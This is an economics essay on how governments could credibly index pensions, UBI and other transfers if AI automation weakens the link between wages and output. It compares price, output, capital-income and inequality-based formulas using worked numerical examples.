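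Suppose a revolution would gain the poor 10 a year, but they can revolt in only one year out of five. If the elite can pay them at most 40 in such a year and pays nothing in other years, the poor average 8 a year and would do better to revolt. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes every year. In this theory, a promise of future redistribution is credible only if the people it benefits keep the power to enforce it.

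Acemoglu and Robinson's argument is about revolutions and voting. Extending it to an economy that no longer needs workers is an inference, and it depends on how much of people's power comes from their work. The next table shows what happens in the two economies compared earlier if half of the workers strike.

| | Output | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook economy, 40 machines | falls from 100 to 66 | falls from 40 to 26 |
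| Textbook economy, 140 machines | falls from 165 to 109 | falls from 66 to 44 |
| Restrepo's economy, 40 machines | falls from 100 to 70 | stays at 40 |
| Restrepo's economy, 140 machines | falls from 200 to 170 | stays at 140 |

A strike costs the owners about a third of their income in the textbook economy but nothing in Restrepo's, where the lost output exactly equals what the strikers would have earned. Real strikes also work by disrupting production before a firm can replace anyone, so they would still give workers some leverage as long as installing the machines took time.

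Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority of workers could choose a constitution that limits their own ability to seize capital, because secure owners save and invest more, which raises wages. This reason for protecting owners would also disappear in Restrepo's economy, where more machines don't raise wages. Workers would then gain from investment only through taxes and transfers, or by owning some of the machines.

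People can vote whether or not they work. Retired people can't strike, but British pensioners won the triple lock, and it has outlasted several governments. This is probably the best evidence against the view that people without economic power lose their transfers. It isn't conclusive, because pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day.

Alaska's record is more mixed. Its government relies mainly on investment income and oil, and much less on taxing residents' work. Every adult citizen can vote, and the dividend still exists after more than 40 years, but it is far less than the formula prescribes. Voters may be able to stop a government from abolishing a transfer but not to make it pay the full amount. Their votes would protect recipients less if the owners of AI systems gained enough political influence to change the rules, as Thompson and colleagues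 fear.

Courts can enforce only rights that people already have. Investors in Argentina's GDP-linked securities held a contract, so a London court could order the country to pay them. Alaskans had only an ordinary law protecting their dividend, and their court upheld the cut.

People who own shares receive income from them without the government having to decide on it each year. The capital-tax problem remains, since a government can tax shares after people have bought them. But a high tax on shares would be unpopular if most voters owned them.

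### When a government should break the rule

Governments would sometimes do a lot of harm if they never overrode their formulas. Brookings calls the Medicare cuts that Congress avoided "devastating." Case 3 would be worse, because wage-indexed pensions would halve while output doubled. Restoring the pensions would cost less than 4 percent of output, and a government that refused on principle would be keeping to a rule written for a different economy.

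Kydland and Prescott's case for rules would be weaker if wages stopped following output. They want economists to compare how different rules would perform and choose one that works well. Until economists understand the economy well enough to do that, Kydland and Prescott recommend simple policies such as constant tax rates. But without the link between wages and output, the effects of a constant benefit formula would change, and economists would have little data on which new rule would work better.

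But overrides are hard to confine to real emergencies, as the Dutch exceptions showed. Congress had a good reason for each Medicare patch, because the cut it prevented would have been harmful. A government in a changing economy could justify an override the same way every year.

A partial solution is to specify in advance what would justify an override and what people would receive in the meantime. For example, a pension law could suspend the wage link if average wages and output per person diverged by more than a set amount, and continue the existing payment until parliament agreed on a new formula. But governments and recipients could then argue about those numbers or try to manipulate them.

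### Ways to bind a government

A constitutional rule is the hardest to break. Alaska has two limits on state spending, one in its constitution and one in ordinary law. According to the Legislative Finance Division, the constitutional limit is binding, while the legislature can exceed the limit in ordinary law and has done so. But the constitutional limit is also easy to obey, because it was about $10.9 billion for the 2026 fiscal year and the spending it covers was only $6.0 billion.

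A constitutional rule is hard to change, which is a disadvantage if the rule turns out to be wrong. A constitutional link between pensions and average wages would prevent a government from cutting pensions in a budget crisis, but it would also lock in the loss in Case 3. A safer provision would protect the right to a payment, or the money that funds it, and leave the choice of index to ordinary law.

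An independent board can change a formula as the economy changes, under less electoral pressure than the government. Its usefulness depends on whether the government must follow its decisions. Alaska's Retirement Management Board, for example, recommends how much the state should pay toward public employees' pensions. For 2027 the governor accepted the full amount for state employees but proposed $37.8 million less than the board recommended for employees of school districts and local governments. The board itself has changed its method several times since 2014, so independence doesn't guarantee a stable rule. A board that could set benefits itself would have more power, but voters might reasonably object to unelected experts controlling that much money.

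Setting money aside in a fund makes a promise more credible because the government doesn't have to find the money later. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of its fund, which was worth $83 billion in 2025 (Fortune), but the state now uses much of the income for other purposes. Individual accounts might have prevented this use of the income, since taking money from a person's own account is more obvious than paying a smaller dividend. Sweden has individual investment accounts alongside its main pension. But a fall in the stock market can reduce payments just when people need them, as it did when Sweden's reserve funds lost value.

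Scheduled reviews are the most flexible of these options. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could pass new tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years, with exceptions for emergencies. The delay would make it much harder to break a promise for short-term gain. But two years might be too long under rapid automation, since wages collapse after about three years in Korinek and Suh's most aggressive scenario.

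A review also needs a sensible default in case legislators can't agree. Medicare's patches were similar to reviews because each had an expiry date, but the default was a large cut in doctors' fees that almost nobody wanted. Congress had to act every time, and doctors had to wait for the result. If the default had been a fee freeze, a missed deadline would have done much less damage, but Congress would also have had less reason to replace the formula.

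## What else a transfer could be tied to

If a government stops indexing a transfer to wages, the main alternatives are prices, output per person, the labor share, capital income, household income and measured inequality.

### Six alternatives to the average wage

The table applies each candidate to the pension used earlier, which pays 0.5 to each of 30 pensioners and costs 15 percent of output at the start. In this example, ten other people own all the machines. The rows for median income and inequality use the incomes of the 60 workers and the ten owners before taxes and transfers. The figures in brackets are pension costs as a share of output.

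| Index | Pension = 0.5 × | Case 1: fewer jobs, higher pay | Case 2: same jobs and pay | Case 3: same jobs, half the pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage, for comparison | wage now ÷ wage at start | 0.75 (11%) | 0.50 (7.5%) | 0.25 (4%) | Falls behind output when the labor share falls |
| Prices | prices now ÷ prices at start | 0.50 (7.5%) | 0.50 (7.5%) | 0.50 (7.5%) | Recipients get none of the growth |
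| Output per person | output per person now ÷ at start | 1.00 (15%) | 1.00 (15%) | 1.00 (15%) | Includes output that residents never receive |
| Labor share | labor share at start ÷ labor share now | 1.00 (15%) | 1.00 (15%) | 2.00 (30%) | Ignores the size of the economy |
| Capital income | capital income now ÷ at start | 1.75 (26%) | 1.75 (26%) | 2.13 (32%) | Volatile, hard to measure and easy to move abroad |
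| Median household income | median now ÷ median at start | 0.75 (11%) | 0.50 (7.5%) | 0.25 (4%) | Mostly follows wages |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | Gini now ÷ Gini at start | 1.25 (19%) | 1.08 (16%) | 1.38 (21%) | Ignores the size of the economy and misses hidden income |

Price indexing protects buying power in all three cases, but pensioners fall behind everyone who gains from automation. American retirees already face this risk. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* projects that if AI speeds up growth, benefits will grow more slowly than GDP, partly because the law ties existing pensions to prices. This would help the federal budget at retirees' expense.

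A price index could also be a poor measure of what pensioners need if automation makes some things cheaper and others more expensive. Suppose machine-made goods fall in price by 40 percent, housing rises by 20 percent, and the average household spends half its money on each. The index falls by 10 percent, but costs rise by 8 percent for a pensioner who spends 80 percent on housing.

Output per person is the only index in the table that keeps pensions at 15 percent of output in every case. A government could also promise a fixed share of GDP. Ye and Benzell, in *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*, simulate a universal basic income (UBI), an unconditional payment to everyone, worth up to 5.1 percent of American GDP. The government would fund it by borrowing for 20 years and then with a progressive income tax. In their model, this leaves workers of every age and skill level better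 off. At today's GDP, 5.1 percent is roughly $4,800 per person a year, which would supplement other income but not replace a wage.

GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which could be a serious flaw if computer chips keep becoming obsolete within a few years. If 80 of the 200 units of output went to replacing old chips, people would have only 120 to live on or invest in growth. An index of net output would subtract the 80.

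A benefit that fell with the labor share would shrink as automation advanced, so the table uses a formula that raises the pension when the share falls. The formula has no upper limit: at a labor share of 7.5 percent, the pension would be 4 and pensions would cost 60 percent of output. The formula would also cut pensions in an ordinary recession if profits fell faster than pay, because the labor share would rise.

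Average household income would behave much like output per person, as long as profits reached domestic households. Median household income better reflects how ordinary people live, but most households live on wages, so it fails in the same way as the average wage. In Case 1 the median rises by half because the middle household still has a job. If more than half of households had no wages, it would fall to zero.

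The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. In the test economy it rises from 0.26 to between 0.56 and 0.71. But if everyone's income doubled, the coefficient wouldn't change, and neither would a pension tied to it. *GAGI* (2026) multiplies GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient. The result is a reasonable measure of welfare but a poor benefit formula, because more inequality would lower the payment. In Case 3 the pension would fall to 0.39 of its starting level while output doubled.

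### The argument for indexing to capital

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI. Their framework has two parts:

output = F(physical capital, instructions)

instructions = G(human thinking, AI software)

Physical capital includes computers and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. Production needs both capital and instructions, so whichever is scarcer limits output. The framework has three stages, depending on how well AI can replace human thinking.

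| Stage | What AI can do | Capital's long-run share of income | Labor's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Help people with their work | Stable, below 100% | The rest |
| Partial automation | Do some essential tasks alone, while others still need people | Stable, below 100% | The rest |
| Transformative AI | Do all essential tasks alone | Approaches 100% | Approaches zero |

AI software's share of income approaches zero at every stage. In the early stages, human thinking is the bottleneck. Once AI can do everything, its owners can copy it onto any available hardware, so the hardware becomes scarce and earns the income. Software's share might rise sharply for a while before it falls. A tax on AI use, such as a charge per token, could therefore raise useful money for some years and then less and less.

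At the last stage, the distribution of capital determines the distribution of income, and capital ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

They conclude that two policies are most likely to reduce inequality permanently. The first is universal basic capital, under which each person owns an equal stake in the country's capital and receives the income from it. The second is a UBI that the government funds with a tax on capital and indexes to capital income.

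The test economy has 100 people, including the pensioners and the ten owners. If the public owned 40 percent of the machines, each person would get 0.16 at the start, 0.56 in Cases 1 and 2, and 0.68 in Case 3. A UBI funded by a 40 percent tax on capital income would pay the same, but only if the government kept raising the payment. If the payment were indexed to prices, it would stay at 0.16.

Growiec and colleagues prefer ownership mainly because a stake in capital grows automatically with capital income, while owners who pay a tax have a reason to lobby for slower indexing. They call this prediction speculative, but it fits the history of Alaska's dividend. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

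The framework is meant to organize proposals, not make forecasts. It assumes income roughly follows what each input contributes to production. If a few AI companies could keep charging high prices, software's share of income might not shrink, and an index based on income from hardware would miss much of the gain.

### Problems with capital income

A transfer tied to capital income would give people an unstable income to live on. Suppose output falls from 5,000 to 4,000 in a recession and total pay falls from 3,000 to 2,500. Capital income, which is the remainder, falls from 2,000 to 1,500, so the transfer shrinks by 25 percent just as people lose their jobs.

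Averaging over five years, as Alaska's formula does, would limit the first year's cut to 5 percent, but it would also delay the gains. If capital income grew by 18 percent a year, as output eventually does in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the five-year average would be about 26 percent below the current year's capital income.

Foreign ownership is harder to deal with. If foreigners own half the machines in Case 2 and pay tax only at home, domestic capital income is 70 instead of 140, and a 40 percent tax on it raises 0.28 per person instead of 0.56. A pension indexed to output per person would still rise to 1, but residents would have only 130 of the 200 units of income, so pensions would cost 23 percent of residents' income instead of 15 percent.

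Under foreign ownership, a transfer tied to an inequality index would fall even though workers were no better off. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership reduces measured inequality within a country, because the richest owners live elsewhere. In this version of Case 2, the Gini-indexed pension would fall from 1.08 to 0.77.

A government could base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales, which are harder to move abroad than profits. Growiec and colleagues attribute this idea to Garman. The government could also sell permits for building computers and robots. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so they would have less opportunity to hide income later.

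Measuring capital income is also difficult. Bastani and colleagues subtract employees' pay from value added. The remainder includes the earnings of self-employed people, the wear on equipment and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. A rise in housing costs could therefore increase the index without any automation. The method could also badly overstate income from short-lived equipment. If a data center earns 30 in a year while its chips lose 25 in value, it has made only 5, but the method would count all 30.

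Isolating the rents from AI would be harder still. These rents are the income beyond what owners need to make their investment worthwhile, and companies can shift them by changing what they charge for AI. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow. If so, an index of AI profits would understate how much AI is already doing. A broad measure of capital income seems safer, even with its flaws.

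Taxing this income might not slow automation much. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a proportional tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before the tax also maximizes it after the tax. The paper notes that a charge per robot would work differently. It treats the profit tax's lack of effect as a drawback because firms in the model automate too much, but this is an advantage for a government that mainly wants revenue. The result covers only firms' choice between workers and machines, and investors who expect high taxes could still build fewer machines.

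### When income must come from something other than work

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) describe three stages in the decline of labor. Technology might first reduce wages, then become able to replace any worker, and finally do the work for less than it costs a person to survive. They call labor "economically redundant" at this last stage. People without savings could no longer live on what they earn, so they would need income from capital or the government.

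Almost nobody can buy private insurance against a permanent fall in the value of their work. Savings wouldn't last, because the median American family's net worth covers about two years of income.

Korinek and Juelfs don't recommend replacing existing benefits before then. While most people can still earn a living, programs for those in need are cheaper than paying everyone. They calculate that a UBI of $1,000 a month for every American would have used up nearly all federal revenue in 2022. Targeting becomes less attractive once most people need support, and means tests become harder to run because capital income is harder to verify than wages.

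They also argue against making benefits conditional on work. As machines produce more, they think it makes sense to phase out paid work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. People who value the structure or purpose of a job could keep working. A work requirement would be justified only if work had benefits that individuals ignored, such as social ties or political stability, and people disagree about how large these benefits are.

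In their model, unconditional transfers also raise wages, because recipients can afford to work less, which makes labor scarcer. That would help during the transition, but the effect would disappear in Restrepo's model, where the cost of compute sets the wage.

One proposal is to start a small UBI now and index it to the part of national income that doesn't come from labor. This part grows when the economy grows and when labor's share of national income falls, so the payment would increase fastest when people needed it most.

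The formula raises the UBI, but not necessarily by enough to replace wages. Suppose the UBI starts at 0.02 per person, or 2 percent of output. In Cases 1 and 2 it rises three and a half times, to 0.07. For someone in Case 1 who used to earn 1, that is 7 percent of their former earnings. To replace wages with the UBI, a government would also have to raise the share of non-labor income it pays out, which the index doesn't do.

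### Taxes that respond to inequality

An older approach is to adjust taxes instead of a single benefit. Burman, Shiller and colleagues (2006), in *The Rising Tide Tax System*, proposed changing income tax rates automatically to hold after-tax inequality steady. Each year, the tax authority would:

1. choose a target, such as each income group's share of after-tax income in 2002
2. estimate what the shares would be under current tax rates
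3. search for the tax rates, and a payment to every household, that bring the shares closest to the target

The rate could never fall as taxable income rose. Under partial indexation, the authority would undo only a set fraction of the change in inequality.

They presented this as insurance. Nobody knows who will gain from future changes in the economy, so people might agree in advance to share the gains and losses. If inequality fell, taxes would become less progressive.

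To test the idea, they calculated the tax rates that would have restored earlier income distributions in 2002. The top 1 percent's share of after-tax income had risen from 7.5 percent in 1979 to 11.4 percent. The top rate before any adjustment was 34.7 percent in a slightly simplified version of the tax system.

| Target year | Share of the change undone | Top rate if people don't respond | Top rate if people report less income at higher rates |
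|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | All | 54.0% | 64.8% |
| 1994 | Half | 46.6% | 56.5% |
| 1994 | One-sixteenth | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| 1979 | All | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| 1979 | Half | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| 1979 | One-sixteenth | 41.6% | 40.6% |

In the last column, raising a rate above 75 percent would lose revenue. Even with the top four brackets taxed at 69.5 percent, the top 1 percent's share stayed more than a third above its 1979 level. Burman and colleagues therefore preferred partial indexation, which works like insurance that covers only a set share of each loss.

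The test cases involve a much larger change. The ten owners' share of income rises from 40 percent to 70 percent in Cases 1 and 2 and to 85 percent in Case 3. Returning it to 40 percent would take an average tax on the owners of 43 percent in the first two cases and 53 percent in the third. Their after-tax income would still double, from 40 to 80. But in the earlier example, investors build new machines only if they can keep 70 percent of the income, so a 43 percent tax would prevent the growth it was meant to share. Undoing a quarter of the change in Cases 1 and 2 would take a tax of only 11 percent.

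The system improves on a new benefit index because it raises the money in the same calculation that sets the payment, and because it responds to inequality from any source. But it needs income data that took about two years to collect, so Burman and colleagues suggested charging a premium first and sending rebates later. It could also do harm in a recession. When top incomes fall most, as they did after the dot-com crash, the formula would cut taxes for the rich and raise them for the poor. Burman and colleagues proposed postponing such increases until the economy had recovered.

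Income on tax returns also leaves out gains on shares that people haven't sold. If the owners of AI companies kept their shares, much of the increase in inequality would not appear in tax data.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Aaron Edlin proposed a simpler trigger in 2011, which they called the "Brandeis tax." As ABA Journal's *Law Profs* describes it, the tax authority would divide the average income of the top 1 percent by the median household income. This ratio was 12.5 in 1980 and 36 in 2006. If it rose above 36, a new tax on the top 1 percent would bring the after-tax ratio back to 36. The extra rate would apply only to income above the threshold for the top 1 percent, about $330,000 at the time.

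The tax would limit inequality, not wealth. Blackman (2011), in *Specifically, we propose an automatic extra tax*, quotes the professors as saying that billionaires could double their income without paying the tax if the median income also doubled. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a post, *A tax on inequality, or a tax to keep inequality at the current level?*, that a limit of 36 would preserve the existing gap instead of reducing it.

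Using the median causes another problem under automation. Suppose the test economy limits an owner's average income to 12 times that of the median household.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average owner's income | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Median income | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ratio before the tax | 9 | 14 | 34 |
| Revenue from the tax | 0 | 20 | 110 |

The tax raises nothing in Case 1, where 20 people have no wages, because the median worker's wage rose. It raises 20 in Case 2, where nobody is worse off than before. A government that relied on the tax to fund unemployment benefits would have no money for them in Case 1, when they are needed most.

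### Combining a floor with a share of the gains

A government could protect recipients from volatile profits by combining two indexes. Suppose it pays each pensioner a floor of 0.4, which follows prices, plus an equal share of 7.5 percent of capital income. At the start that share is 0.1, so the total is 0.5, as before. In Cases 1 and 2 the total rises to 0.75, and in Case 3 to 0.83.

If capital income then halved in Case 2, the pension would fall by 23 percent, to 0.58, while a pension tied entirely to capital income would fall by half. But the more stable pension would also gain less, rising to only 0.75 in Case 2 instead of 1.75. Pensions would then cost about 11 percent of output, down from 15 percent at the start. The floor also needs reliable funding. It costs 12 a year, but in Case 3 a 25 percent payroll tax raises only 7.5.

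OpenAI's proposals include a public wealth fund and safety-net programs that respond quickly to disruption, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that the fund would pass proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens. The safety-net programs could help people soon after they lose their jobs, while a new fund would need years to build up.

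Anthropic also wants to give people capital early, through accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. It acknowledges that they would grow too slowly to make up for job losses in the near future. At a 5 percent annual return, money takes about 14 years to double.

For people who are out of work for years, Anthropic suggests that benefits gradually converge on a common floor and stop tracking past wages. One way to do this would be:

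benefit = (1 − *a*) × half of old wage + *a* × floor

Here *a* rises from 0 to 1 over several years. If the floor is 0.5, a person who used to earn 2 would start with 1, get 0.75 halfway through and end with 0.5. Someone who used to earn 0.6 would start with 0.3, get 0.4 halfway through and also end with 0.5.

This seems fair when neither person is likely to return to their old job. The gradual change also gives the higher earner time to move to a cheaper home or pay off debts. A common floor can also cover graduates who never had a wage to replace.

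But Anthropic doesn't specify how the floor would grow. If it followed average wages, it would halve in Case 3, and the problem with wage indexing would return. If it followed prices, people without work would fall further behind every year. A floor that follows output per person would avoid both problems, though a government might want to prevent it from falling in a recession.

### Which problems a new index solves

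Output per person is the strongest candidate for a general replacement for wages. Using it removes the composition effect and keeps pensions from shrinking relative to the economy, and it fluctuates less than capital income. Where foreigners own many of the machines, net national income per person would be better because it excludes profits sent abroad and the cost of replacing old equipment.

Indexing pensions to output per person would make them adequate, but also insolvent unless the tax that funds them also changed. They would cost 30 in each of the three test cases, and the 25 percent payroll tax would cover at most half of that. A 15 percent tax on all income would raise exactly 30 in each case.

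The index also doesn't determine who gets the money. In Case 1, pensioners could receive twice as much while the 20 people without jobs received nothing. Those 20 need a benefit that starts soon after they lose their wages, and national output data can't identify them.

A transfer tied to profits or GDP could still be manipulated. Reclassifying workers as self-employed would no longer affect the benefit, but companies could report profits abroad, and governments could dispute how to measure GDP, as Argentina did with its bondholders.

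A new index also wouldn't stop a government from overriding the formula. An output-indexed pension would be most expensive after rapid growth, when the owners of capital would have the most to gain from cutting it. Equal ownership of capital would be harder to undo, but people's income would then depend on profits, so they would also need a guaranteed minimum income.
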